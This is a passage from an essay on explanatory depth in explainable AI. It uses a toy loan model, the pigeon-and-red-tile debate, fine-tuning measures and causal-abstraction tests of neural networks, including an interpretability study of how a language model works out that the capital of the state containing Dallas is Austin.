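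The number in front of t² is about 4.9 for the Earth's mass and radius, and about 1.9 for those of Mars. An object therefore falls about 44 metres in three seconds on Earth and about 17 metres on Mars. Newton's laws also explain Galileo's law, because they show how it would have differed if the Earth had been heavier or larger.

Restricting Galileo's law to planets with the Earth's mass and radius would not make it deeper. Mars would no longer be an exception, but we still couldn't use the law to predict what happens there. Similarly, the rule "for applicants with a debt of 8, granted if income is at least 36" has no exceptions, but it is no deeper than the same rule without the proviso about debt. To deepen it, we have to show how debt affects the decision.

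Biologists have done something similar with the Hardy-Weinberg law, which predicts how common different combinations of genes will be in the next generation. It assumes random mating and no migration, mutation or differences in fitness. More complicated equations include several of these factors as variables, so biologists can calculate their effects.

The loan model's rules follow this pattern twice. The score rule includes debt, which the income rule treats as fixed. The rule with the default rate includes the training data, which the score rule treats as fixed. It also explains why the score rule contains a 20, much as Newton's laws explain the 4.9 in Galileo's law.

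### More history or more detail

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. This suggests that we could also compare explanations by how much of that history they give. For example, an explanation could add why our applicant has a debt of 8, or why so many borrowers failed to repay in the year the bank collected its data. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that such additions improve an explanation, but think one can also improve it without going further back in that history.

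The applicant can learn from the statement "her debt was a cause of the refusal" that she might have got the loan without that debt, but not how much less debt would have been enough, or whether more income would have made up for it. She can work out both from the score rule, using the same two facts about her. Hitchcock and Woodward think that Lewis's original theory misses this kind of depth, because each of its causal claims covers only one question about what would have happened otherwise. Lewis's later theory requires that many changes to the cause would produce changes in the effect. That is much closer to their view, though they doubt that he would have counted the general pattern as part of the explanation.

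### Which changes count

Comparing ranges is easy when one contains the other. The score rule is right wherever the income rule is right and in 204 further cases, so we can compare them without deciding how much each case matters. When the ranges only overlap, we need a way to measure them, which Hitchcock and Woodward do not supply.

*Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a conference abstract, argues that there is no satisfactory way to measure the range of interventions a generalization survives. Counting them fails because a generalization that survives one possible intervention also survives infinitely many nearly identical ones. If a rule about a car's gear stick holds when the driver moves the stick with one motion, it also holds for countless slightly different motions. The abstract argues that judging interventions by their importance or variety also fails, and gives the example of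 a sample of water that has frozen in a freezer. One generalization about the water answers more varied questions, and ones at least as important, but another intuitively explains the freezing better because the cause it cites is in proportion to the effect.

Counting is more feasible for trained models than for gear sticks, because a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so a model has a finite number of possible inputs. But the result can still depend on which inputs we count. On the 800 inputs, the income rule is right 596 times and the rule "granted if debt is at most 5" is right 560 times. If we count only the 400 inputs with incomes from 20 to 39, the debt rule is right 350 times and the income rule 286 times. The rules and the model are the same in both counts, and the definition of depth doesn't specify whether to stop at an income of 39 or 59.

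Counting only the people who actually apply to a bank as relevant inputs is sensible for some purposes, but it can make a shallow rule look deep. If every applicant had a debt of 7, 8 or 9, with incomes still spread from 20 to 59, the income rule would be right on 116 of 120 inputs, or almost 97%. The bank would learn how bad the rule was only when it began to attract different customers. For image networks, counting every possible input would be absurd, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like random noise. Whoever tests a rule has to choose a set of changes that is wider than the usual cases but still worth asking about, and state it along with the result. Without that, a claim that one rule has a wider range than another is incomplete, unless one range contains the other.

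### When accuracy and depth conflict

A deeper generalization can be less accurate about a particular case. Suppose an auditor works out how the loan model combines income and debt but gets the threshold slightly wrong. Her rule is "granted if income minus twice debt is at least 22". With debt at 8, it is right on 38 of 40 incomes, while the income rule is right on all 40. Over all 800 inputs, the auditor's rule is right 760 times, against 596 for the income rule. The auditor's rule better describes what the model's decisions depend on, but the income rule gives better predictions for an applicant who cannot change her debt of 8.

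Hitchcock and Woodward think this happens often in science. A biological theory of plant growth may include many influences on height besides water and fertilizer, but predict the effect of water less exactly than an equation fitted to measurements of this plant. They also cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued in 1983 that the same is true of physics. To apply a fundamental law to a real system, physicists have to ignore some influences and replace difficult equations with simpler ones. The result is often less accurate than a law found directly by experiment, such as one describing how quickly an unstable isotope decays.

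Near the input being explained, LIME's linear formula may predict a large network's outputs better than a simplified account of the whole network does, even if that account covers far more cases.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, includes accuracy, broader scope and more abstract variables among the things that make an explanation deeper. We can use these criteria to rank two explanations when one is better in some respect and no worse in the others, but not to choose between the auditor's rule and the income rule. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, distinguish five dimensions (accuracy, precision, insensitivity to changes, how easy the explanation is to grasp, and how well it fits with other knowledge) and find that they often conflict.

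Precision and insensitivity conflict even in the loan model, because the more precisely we describe what we want explained, the fewer changes leave it the same. With a debt of 8, the model would have refused our applicant at any income from 20 to 35, but any change in income would have changed her score of 14.

### Fine-tuning

Physicists often distrust an explanation that works only if some number has almost exactly the right value. Azhar and Loeb (2020), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, argue that what such explanations lack is depth, and they propose a way to calculate it. For each parameter in the explanation, one compares the whole range of values it could have with the range that leaves the outcome roughly unchanged:

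fine-tuning = log₁₀ (whole range ÷ range that leaves the outcome unchanged)

If nine tenths of the possible values would change the outcome, the fine-tuning is 1. If none would, it is 0. The measure of depth then combines all the parameters:

depth = 1 ÷ [(1 + fine-tuning of parameter 1) × (1 + fine-tuning of parameter 2) × …]

The result is 1 if no parameter needs tuning and approaches 0 as the tuning becomes extreme. Adding a parameter lowers it, unless the outcome is insensitive to that parameter.

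Their main example is the shape of space. Measurements suggest that space today is flat, or very nearly, so ordinary Euclidean geometry applies to it. Flatness requires a particular density of matter and energy, and the actual density is within about 0.3% of it. In the big-bang model of the early 1970s, any deviation from the required density grows over time. For space to be this flat now, the density 10⁻³⁴ seconds after the beginning must have matched the required value to about one part in 10⁵². If the starting density could have been anything up to ten times the required value, the formula gives this model's explanation of flatness a depth of about 0.02. According to cosmic inflation, the very early universe expanded extremely fast, which brought it close to flatness from almost any starting density. Azhar and Loeb find that the depth jumps to nearly 1 once the universe has grown by a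 factor of about 10²⁶ during inflation.

The formula seems to give the right answer here, since cosmologists generally think inflation explains flatness better. But it measures how much can change while the outcome stays the same, whereas Hitchcock and Woodward's range of invariance is how much can change while the generalization stays true. Azhar and Loeb acknowledge the difference and think their measure captures an aspect of depth that the older account leaves out.

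The loan model shows how much the two can differ. Azhar and Loeb designed their formula for physics, but we can adapt it by counting inputs. If our applicant's debt stays at 8, the model refuses her at 16 of the 40 incomes. If her income stays at 30, it refuses her at 14 of the 20 debts. The formula gives the explanation of her refusal a depth of 0.62. For an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 19, the same counts are 38 and 19, and the depth is 0.96. Yet the same rule explains both refusals, and it is right on all 800 inputs. If the model refused everybody, the formula would give the maximum depth of 1, although neither income nor debt would then explain anything.

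Azhar and Loeb consider a version of this worry when they ask why an explanation should include parameters at all if the deepest explanations are those whose outcomes hardly depend on them. They reply that physicists include a parameter because they need it to describe the system or to make sense of the model. This is reasonable in cosmology, where the theory already fixes which quantities matter. But an auditor of a trained model often wants to find out which quantities matter, and a formula can't help her do that if it doesn't distinguish an insensitive output from an irrelevant input.

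Another example shows how the measure depends on the precision of the data. Azhar and Loeb draw random numbers from a known distribution and compare two formulas that might explain the numbers' average and spread. The correct formula always comes out deeper than a more complicated rival, for instance by 0.362 to 0.111 with 10,000 numbers. But in the same trials, the correct formula's depth falls from 0.578 with 100 numbers to 0.222 with ten million, because more data determine the average and spread more precisely and so leave less room for the parameters to vary. This matters less for Azhar and Loeb's purpose than it may seem, since they mainly want to compare explanations of the same data. But it would be strange to conclude that the correct explanation became less deep because someone collected more data.

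Their measure is more useful for showing how easily the outcome could have been different. The heavily indebted man can learn from it that few single changes would have got him the loan. Inflation's advantage does not have to rest only on the insensitivity of the outcome, because the theory also introduces a variable, the amount of early expansion, and shows how flatness depends on it. That is a gain in depth by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard too.

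### Explanations that agree with each other

People who explain opaque models also look for robustness, but they often mean that the explanation itself should not change without good reason. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria. A single method, such as a particular kind of saliency map, should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. They write the requirement for similar cases roughly like this:

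if distance (case 1, case 2) < ε, then distance (explanation 1, explanation 2) < δ

A case is an input together with its output, and the user chooses the tolerances ε and δ to suit the purpose. The other criterion is that methods with the same goal should agree about the same case and should not give matching explanations for clearly different cases. Schuster and Boge require each method to pass on its own first, because several unreliable methods could agree by accident.

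Popular explanation methods have failed in several studies. In one, most of the saliency maps tested looked strikingly similar whether the network was trained or had random parameters, so the maps can't have shown much about what the network had learned. In another, researchers shifted all the input values by a constant amount, and several kinds of saliency map changed even though the network's predictions stayed the same. In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

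Failing these tests is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing them is weaker evidence in its favor. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and that nobody has yet established how strongly meeting their criteria correlates with correctness. Consistent explanations can also be shallow. Two methods might both return the income rule for every applicant with a debt of about 8. They would agree with each other and treat similar applicants alike, but both would leave out debt.

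A deep explanation may seem to break the requirement that different cases get different explanations. The score rule explains every approval and every refusal by the loan model. The explanations differ if we count each applicant's income and debt as part of them, but the rule is the same for everyone. Schuster and Boge allow some different cases to share an explanation, and suggest relaxing the requirement further where we know of such exceptions. With a rule that covers the whole model, every case would be an exception.

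Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation that contains a generalization by changing an input, working out what the generalization predicts, and comparing the prediction with the actual output, as we did 800 times with the loan model. This tests whether the explanation is right about what the output depends on, though not whether it correctly describes the calculations inside the model. Schuster and Boge conclude that consistency is in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, since there is usually no independent record to check them against. That is too pessimistic about explanations that contain a generalization, but consistency matters more for a bare saliency map, which doesn't predict any particular output and so can't be tested this way.

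## Choosing variables that are abstract and specific enough

A list of all 800 loan decisions and the rule "granted if income minus twice debt is at least 20" are correct on the same inputs. But hardly anyone would think the list explains our applicant's refusal as well as the rule does.

Some of the rule's advantages over the list still come from its range. The rule covers someone with an income of 70 and a debt of 25, who scores exactly 20 and gets the loan, while the list ends at an income of 59. The rule is also easier to correct, because the retraining that raises the threshold to 25 changes one number in the rule but 96 entries in the list. But the rule would seem better even if the bank never retrained the model and only these 800 kinds of applicant existed.

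Buijsman raises the same problem about networks. The function a network computes is a perfectly accurate generalization about its outputs, and in principle we could write it as a list of every possible input with its output. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, the number of entries would have more than 360,000 digits. He thinks such a list explains the outputs poorly, partly because its variables are not abstract enough. They are the colour values of single pixels, when what matters may be whether the picture shows a wheel.

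### Scarlet or red

Philosophers often discuss the choice of variables with an example from Stephen Yablo, which *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) also uses. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else pecks at a scarlet tile. Most people find "the tile was red" a better explanation than "the tile was scarlet". "Red" is the more abstract variable, since scarlet is only one shade of red.

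The problem with "scarlet" depends on what it is contrasted with, and *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard, 2020) considers several options. If the contrast is every other colour, the explanation implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson tile, which is false. We could instead treat each shade as a separate value and list the shades that make the pigeon peck. This lookup table is right about every colour, but it separates scarlet from crimson for no reason. If the contrast is a single colour that the pigeon ignores, such as cyan, the explanation is right about both colours but makes no prediction about any other.

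In 2010, Woodward tried to explain the advantage of "red" with a requirement called proportionality. Under it, an explanation should give accurate information about when the outcome would be different, and it should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the outcome. The second condition counts against lookup tables. The list of loan decisions has 380 separate entries for refused applicants, although the differences between them don't affect the decision.

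This ban turned out to be too strict. The philosophers Shapiro and Sober imagined a quantity that is 6 when its cause is 3 and also when its cause is 22. It would be odd to call "it is 6 because the cause is 3" a poor explanation for leaving out 22. Similarly, the loan model gives our applicant a score of 14. It gives the same score to someone with an income of 20 and a debt of 3, but we can explain her score without mentioning the other person.

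Woodward accepts the objection and now asks only that an explanation show as fully as possible how the outcome depends on its causes. By this standard the list of shades is as good as "red", though longer, and the same should hold for the list of loan decisions. Blanchard is not entirely convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example should make us stop preferring "red".

### Red, or food, or a tickle

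The contrast between scarlet and cyan comes from *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014). It meets the 2010 proportionality requirement perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the requirement gives us no reason to prefer "red". To get the right answer, we would have to add that a variable should cover all the conditions under which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck.

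Franklin-Hall argues that this addition goes much too far. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. Then we could say it pecked because it saw something red, got food, felt a tickle or received the stimulation. This is true, and it is more abstract and covers more cases than "red" does. But it is clearly a worse explanation of this particular peck, because nobody could learn from it which of the four causes made the pigeon peck.

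The same problem arises beyond the pigeon example, because nearly every outcome has several possible causes. A bat or dynamite can break a vase, and whiskey or salmonella can make a person vomit. A theory that always ranked the more complete variable higher would therefore nearly always select the whole list of possible causes.

We can build the same case for the loan model. Suppose the bank also refuses anyone who is under 18 or gives a false address. We could then tell our applicant that she scored below 20, or was under 18, or gave a false address. This explanation covers every refusal the bank makes, but she is an adult who gave her real address, so "you scored below 20" would be more useful to her.

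### Blanchard's definitions

Blanchard replies that we can prefer "red" to "scarlet" without having to prefer the long list to "red". He starts by defining abstraction. An explanation that cites the variable X₁ is more abstract than one that cites X₂ if:

the actual value of X₂ implies the actual value of X₁, but not the other way round

His definition of specificity applies when the more abstract variable is an "or" statement:

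X₁ = 1 exactly when X₂ = 1 or X₃ = 1 or … or Xₙ = 1

Suppose changing X₂ alone would have changed the outcome, but changing any other variable alone would not have. Then, other things being equal, the explanation that cites X₂ is better than the one that cites X₁.

In the pigeon example, let Red be 1 if the tile is red and 0 if it is any other colour. Let Scarlet be 1 if the tile is scarlet and 0 if it is cyan. Let Any be 1 if the tile is red or the pigeon gets food or a tickle, and 0 otherwise. Scarlet = 1 implies Red = 1, which implies Any = 1, and neither implication holds in reverse. Any is therefore the most abstract of the three and Scarlet the least.

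Red is better than Scarlet because it gives us the same information and more. Changing the tile to cyan makes it not red, so the rule about Red already covers that change. It also correctly predicts that the pigeon would still peck at a crimson tile and ignore a green one.

Any is not better than Red in this way. Setting Any to 0 requires that the tile isn't red and that nobody feeds or tickles the pigeon. So the rule about Any doesn't predict what happens if someone only swaps the red tile for a green one. Given that rule alone, the pigeon may have pecked because it was tickled. Each explanation contains information that the other lacks, and Blanchard concludes that covering more possible causes gives Any no overall advantage.

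The explanation that cites Red is better than the one that cites Any because it is more specific. Any = 1 exactly when Red = 1, Food = 1 or Tickle = 1. The tile was red, and nobody fed or tickled the pigeon. Changing only the tile's color to green would have stopped the pigeon from pecking, but it would still have pecked if someone had only fed or tickled it.

The same argument doesn't lead back from red to scarlet, even though Red = 1 exactly when Scarlet = 1 or OtherRed = 1. Here OtherRed is 1 if the tile is some other shade of red, and 0 if it is a colour other than red or cyan. Setting OtherRed to 0 means making the tile a colour such as green, and then the pigeon doesn't peck. A change to either variable would have changed the outcome, so specificity doesn't favour Scarlet.

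The difference is that shades exclude each other. A tile can't be scarlet and crimson all over, so giving it one shade removes any other. A red tile, food and a tickle can be present at once, and removing one leaves the others. We should therefore merge alternatives that have the same effect, but keep factors separate if they can vary independently. If our applicant's debt stays at 8, "her income was below 36" is a better explanation of why she was refused than "her income was 30", for the same reason that "red" is better than "scarlet".

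### Where specificity needs help

The definition has trouble when an outcome has two sufficient causes. If the bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, changing only the race or only the wealth of an applicant who is both makes no difference, because he still gets the loan. Blanchard deals with such cases by also counting changes that would have mattered in suitable other circumstances. For example, changing the applicant's race would have mattered if he had not been wealthy. Philosophers have not agreed on exactly which circumstances are suitable.

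An explanation sometimes needs an "or" statement. Blanchard discusses four islands joined by bridges, two of which have an odd number of bridges. A walker can't cross every bridge once and return to the start, because each visit to an island uses one bridge to arrive and another to leave. The walk is impossible if the first island has an odd number of bridges, or the second, or the third, or the fourth. To be specific, we must add which islands are odd. But we still need the general statement, because removing a bridge from each of the two odd islands may make the other two odd, and the walk would still be impossible. Similarly, someone who fails two of a bank's five checks needs to know which two, and also that failing any one of the five is enough for a refusal.

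Blanchard limits his account to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck, he thinks a list of everything that makes them peck is a perfectly good answer. For trained models, this means specificity applies to local explanations, not global ones. A regulator who asks when the bank refuses people should hear about the false addresses, even though that information is of no use to our applicant.

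### Details that stop mattering

Woodward thinks a variable like Any is a bad choice even for general questions. If someone blindfolds the pigeon, red tiles no longer affect it, but tickling still does. We can predict this if we treat red, food and tickling as separate causes, but not if we combine them into one variable. The regulator's list should therefore keep the bank's reasons separate, so that she can work out what happens if the bank stops checking addresses.

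He justifies abstract variables with an idea he calls conditional irrelevance. Fine details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, given some more abstract variable, if three things are true:

1. Some changes to the abstract variable change the outcome.
2. Some changes to the details change the outcome.
3. Once the abstract variable has a fixed value, no further change to the details that is consistent with this value changes the outcome.

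The tile's exact shade affects whether the pigeon pecks only by determining whether the tile is red. Similarly, income and debt affect the loan model's decision only through the score. An applicant with an income of 32 and a debt of 9 scores 14, the same as our applicant, and the model refuses both. We saw that the rule "adding 2 to income and 1 to debt never changes the score" explains no decision by itself, but it lets us replace two numbers with one. This reduces 800 inputs to 78 possible scores, which we can then divide into those below 20 and those of 20 or more.

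Physics depends on the same kind of simplification. The behaviour of a gas depends on the positions and velocities of its molecules. But once we know quantities such as its temperature and pressure, almost no further differences between the molecules affect its large-scale behaviour. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who point out that without such simplification we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer, a possibility they call "model chaos".

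Woodward claims only that the abstract explanation is no worse than the detailed one in such cases. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, goes further and argues that explanations in other sciences can be deeper than explanations in fundamental physics. On his view, abstraction makes an explanation better even when it doesn't help us answer more questions about the system being explained. As Woodward describes the argument, this is because abstract explanations apply to more possible systems, including ones that the laws of physics rule out. The ideal gas law, for example, would also hold in a world whose molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics.

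Woodward replies that the law would also hold if little men moved the molecules around in the right way, and that this hardly makes it a better explanation of real gases. He thinks it matters instead that the actual quantum laws have some general features that lead to the gas law, while their other details make no difference. This seems right about depth, which concerns the system we are explaining. "Refused because the score was below 20" would also be true at a bank that calculated scores from rent and savings, but that tells our applicant nothing more about her own bank.

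Woodward may still rate lookup tables too highly. He requires an explanation to show how the outcome depends on its causes, and doesn't accept that economists have explained the stock market if its behaviour merely follows in principle from fundamental physics. A list of 800 decisions shows each decision, but someone would have to work out from the entries that one thousand of debt counts as much as two thousand of income. The rule states this directly, which is an advantage besides being easier to remember.

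### The dragonfly and the banana

Finding the right variable can be hard in practice. For example, a network labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana". Buijsman compares explanations that cite the colours of particular pixels, the yellow shovel, or the picture being mostly yellow. He prefers "mostly yellow" because the network is unlikely to react only when those exact pixels are yellow.

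The network's correct labels for a red or blue shovel are good evidence that the colour matters, but they don't show which explanation is right, because recolouring the shovel changes all three variables at once. The table shows what each explanation predicts for that change and for other changes that would distinguish the explanations.

| Change to the photograph | These pixels are yellow | The shovel is yellow | The picture is mostly yellow |
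|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue shovel | not banana | not banana | not banana |
| Flipped left to right | not banana | banana | banana |
| Small yellow shovel on a grey floor | not banana | banana | not banana |
| Yellow cloth over the same pixels, no shovel | banana | not banana | banana |

The small shovel also shows a gap in the ranking by abstraction. "The shovel is yellow" implies "the picture is mostly yellow" only when the shovel fills most of the picture, as it does here. To compare the two by Blanchard's definition, we have to include the shovel's size in the variable, as in "a yellow shovel fills most of the picture".

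Specificity can then exclude explanations that are too abstract, such as "something in the picture is yellow". The shovel, the dragonfly and the background can each change colour independently, and if changing only the shovel affects the label, we should mention the shovel. "The picture is mostly yellow" avoids this objection, because two objects can't each fill more than half of a picture. A large yellow shovel and a large yellow wall are alternatives, like two shades of red, so we may merge them if they have the same effect on the label.

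The definitions help us rank explanations whose predictions are correct, but we need experiments to find out which explanations those are. "Mostly yellow" probably wouldn't pass every experiment. A decent network presumably recognizes many photographs of lemons and yellow school buses, so a mostly yellow picture can't always be enough for the label "banana". The shovel may share another property with bananas, such as a smooth surface. "Mostly yellow" may therefore predict how the network responds to small changes to this photograph, but not how it labels most other yellow pictures.

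Concept-based explanations try to find suitable variables in the network's internal activity, such as a pattern that goes with wheels when the network labels a picture "car". Some methods find these patterns automatically, and people then have to work out what each one stands for. Buijsman regards concept-based explanations as a step towards the right level of abstraction, as long as people interpret the patterns correctly.

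Such a method can suggest a variable, but justifying it takes more evidence. Suppose researchers find that a pattern they call "yellow" is strong when the network processes the dragonfly photograph. The pattern may have no influence on the label, or it may respond to shiny plastic as well as to yellow. The researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the label changes. They would also have to keep the pattern fixed while changing other things, to see whether the label depends on anything the pattern leaves out.

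### Features without names

A network may also rely on a feature that people have no word for. Suppose we can calculate one such feature, "feature 17", from the pixels. Blanchard's definition of abstraction still applies even if nobody knows what feature 17 means, because the pixel values imply its value and not the other way round.

Specificity is harder to apply. We know from the meanings of the words that a tile can't be scarlet and crimson all over, but we don't know whether a picture can be high in both feature 17 and feature 18. We would have to search for such a picture, and if we found none, it might not exist or we might not have looked hard enough. Feature 17 may also amount to an "or" statement. If it is high whenever a picture is mostly yellow or contains a curved shape, then "the label was 'banana' because feature 17 was high" has much the same defect as "red, or food, or a tickle".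 It correctly identifies a step toward the label, but we can't tell from it what in the picture was responsible.

A more basic difficulty, which arises even in the loan model, is that whether a variable makes a difference can depend on which other variables we choose. We can describe our applicant by her income and debt, or equally well by her score and debt, since we can calculate her income from those. With the usual variables, income and debt, reducing her debt from 8 to 5 and changing nothing else gets her the loan. With score and debt, "changing nothing else" means keeping her score at 14, so her income has to fall to 24 and she still doesn't get the loan. Specificity can therefore favour different explanations depending on which description we use.

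In the loan model, it is clear which variables to hold fixed, because people enter income and debt separately. But the features inside a network aren't labeled this way. If two methods divide the same internal activity into different features, we can judge specificity only after we have a reason to prefer one division. Tests of causal abstraction may provide that reason, since they compare changes inside the network with changes in a simpler account of it.

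Conditional irrelevance is easier to test without naming the features. We can keep feature 17 fixed, change the pixels in other ways, and check whether the label stays the same. But the final scores from which a network picks its label always pass this test, because they determine the label, and "it answered 'banana' because 'banana' had the highest score" explains very little. We also need to know how the feature depends on the picture.

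Some outputs may have no short explanation at this level. Adversarial perturbations change the label a network gives an image, but are too slight to change variables like "mostly yellow" or "contains a dragonfly". The fine details can therefore affect the label even when all the variables we have words for stay the same. Woodward allows exceptions if the details are irrelevant in nearly all cases, which for an image network might mean nearly all ordinary photographs. If the details matter for ordinary photographs too, he would say that the abstract explanation is inadequate.

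## Explaining a model by its internal mechanisms

A bank could program the loan model as a formula or as a list of all 800 decisions. Both programs would give every applicant the same answer, so nobody could tell them apart by entering different incomes and debts. But the formula program calculates a score and compares it with 20, while the list program only looks up an entry. We have to look inside the program to find out which one the bank uses. Neural networks can also produce the same outputs through different calculations, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability intervene on a network's internal calculations as well as on its inputs.

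Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Researchers can pause the network at any layer, read all the activations, overwrite some of them and let the network finish. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with a living brain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that computing power is the only limit on such experiments with artificial networks.

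As we saw with the pattern called "yellow", reading activations doesn't show whether they affect the output. To find out, researchers have to overwrite them. Overwriting them with zeros or random numbers may put the network into a state that no input would produce, and its output may then reveal little about how it normally works. In an interchange intervention, researchers instead copy the new activations from a run of the same network on another input.

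### Swapping one internal state

Suppose a network adds three digits. Someone suspects that it adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular group of activations, called a site, before it adds the third. If so, the site should hold 3 for the input (1, 2, 3), where the network outputs 6. For (4, 5, 7), where the network outputs 16, the site should hold 9.

The test is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but to overwrite the site with its state from (4, 5, 7). If the suspicion is right, the rest of the network adds 9 and 3, and the output is 12. Other hypotheses about the site make other predictions:

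| What the site stores | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two digits | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two digits | 1 + (5 + 7) | 13 |
| First digit only | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
| Second digit only | 1 + 5 + 3 | 9 |
| Sum of all three digits | 4 + 5 + 7 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

An output of 12 counts against all the other hypotheses in the table, whereas an output of 9 would count against all but two of them. Some swaps are less informative. For example, if the state comes from (2, 5, 4), the output should be 10 whether the site stores the sum of the first two digits or the sum of the last two.

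A single correct prediction could also be luck. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ways to choose one input to run and another to copy from. Researchers usually test a sample of these pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction.

The site should hold 9 for both (3, 6, 0) and (4, 5, 7). If the first two digits matter only through their sum, copying the site's value from either input should give 12.

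### Causal abstraction

Swaps like these test for causal abstraction. We can treat an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. A network is also a causal model, with far more variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues' condition is roughly:

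translation of (network's state after an intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention

In the addition example, copying the site's state from (4, 5, 7) should make the network output 12, which is also the algorithm's answer when we set "sum of the first two" to 9.

In the simplest kind of causal abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of activations. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to illustrate this. It takes two pairs of numbers and determines whether the numbers match in both pairs or differ in both. For the first pair, one internal unit subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to the variable "the first pair matches".

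Networks that learn from data are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they found no separate groups of activations for the algorithm's variables. They did find the variables after rotating the activations, which means describing the same state with new numbers that are weighted sums of the old ones. For example, a network with two activations, p and q, might store one variable as p + q and another as p − q. Changing only the first variable requires raising or lowering both p and q by the same amount. Geiger and colleagues call such a redescription a translation and allow one before grouping the activations. The objections to causal abstraction mostly concern which translations to allow.

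### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. In one case, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, or worked out the state first. The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features contribute to an output on a particular prompt. They found that features for "Dallas" led to features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer.

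They then intervened on the middle step. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". This resembles the swap in the addition network. If the "Texas" features had merely accompanied the answer, or if the model had relied entirely on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, the answer should have stayed the same. The swap doesn't rule out a memorized link that also contributes but is too weak to override the "California" features.

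This result explains one output well. The model produced "Austin" because the middle step represented Texas rather than California, and the swap tests this contrast by intervention and confirms it. Swapping in the features for more states would show how widely this explanation applies on the same prompt.

An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt describes one run of the model, so it can't show how far the explanation applies to other prompts. A general claim that the model always finds the state first when it names a capital from a city would have to hold for Houston and Oakland, for questions in French, and for phrasings that were rare in training. The model may find the state first for some cities and have memorized the answer for others. In its summary, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents the case as a simple example. To support the general claim, researchers would have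 to repeat the swap on a varied set of prompts, including some where they expect it to fail.

### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

The Dallas case suggests that the model carries out a two-step algorithm, but philosophers have long disagreed about what such a claim means. If a system carries out an algorithm whenever we can match its states to the algorithm's steps, the claim is trivial. We could label a rock's state at one o'clock "step 1" and its state at two o'clock "step 2", and in this way find any program we like in the rock. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made arguments of this kind in 1988 and 1992. David Chalmers responded that the system's parts must also affect each other in the way the algorithm requires.

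Geiger and colleagues make this response precise. They hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after a permitted translation. The labels on the rock fail this test because nothing ensures that the rock's later states would have changed as the program requires if its state at one o'clock had been different.

They also argue that causal abstraction underpins computational explanation, which explains a system's behaviour by the algorithm it carries out. They adopt Woodward's view that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An algorithm that abstracts a network lets us answer these questions in familiar terms, such as "the sum of the first two digits", and each answer corresponds to an operation that someone could perform on the network.

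The same relation helps determine what an internal state represents. To represent something, the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. The site in the addition network would meet all three conditions. It varies with the sum of the first two digits, later layers use it to calculate the total, and after the swap it represents their sum as 9 when the digits are 1 and 2.

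Geiger and colleagues concede that implementation "is not enough" for explaining behaviour that nobody has observed yet. We see only a small sample of what a model does, and may also want to know how it will behave after further training. Many tasks, such as summarizing a text, have no exact boundaries. An algorithm can therefore pass every test on the chosen inputs and fail on others.

One example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If she uses a general algorithm for this, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, her internal state represented at most sameness in some limited domain, not sameness in general.

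There is some evidence that knowing the algorithm helps with such predictions. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Geiger and colleagues, located meaningful variables inside models and used them to predict how well the models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers may fail when the price is in Turkish lira. Roughly, models succeeded when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already had.

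### When almost any algorithm fits

If we put no limits on translations, the problem of the rock returns. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under some assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different states in each layer, that for each possible output every layer has a state that produces it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

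The addition network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose it actually adds the last two digits first. Its state after (1, 2, 3) still differs from its state after any other input, so a complicated enough translation can recover all three digits from that state and calculate 1 + 2. If someone sets "the sum of the first two" to 9, the translation can select a state from which the remaining layers output 9 + 3 = 12. The wrong hypothesis passes because the translation, not the network, adds the first two digits.

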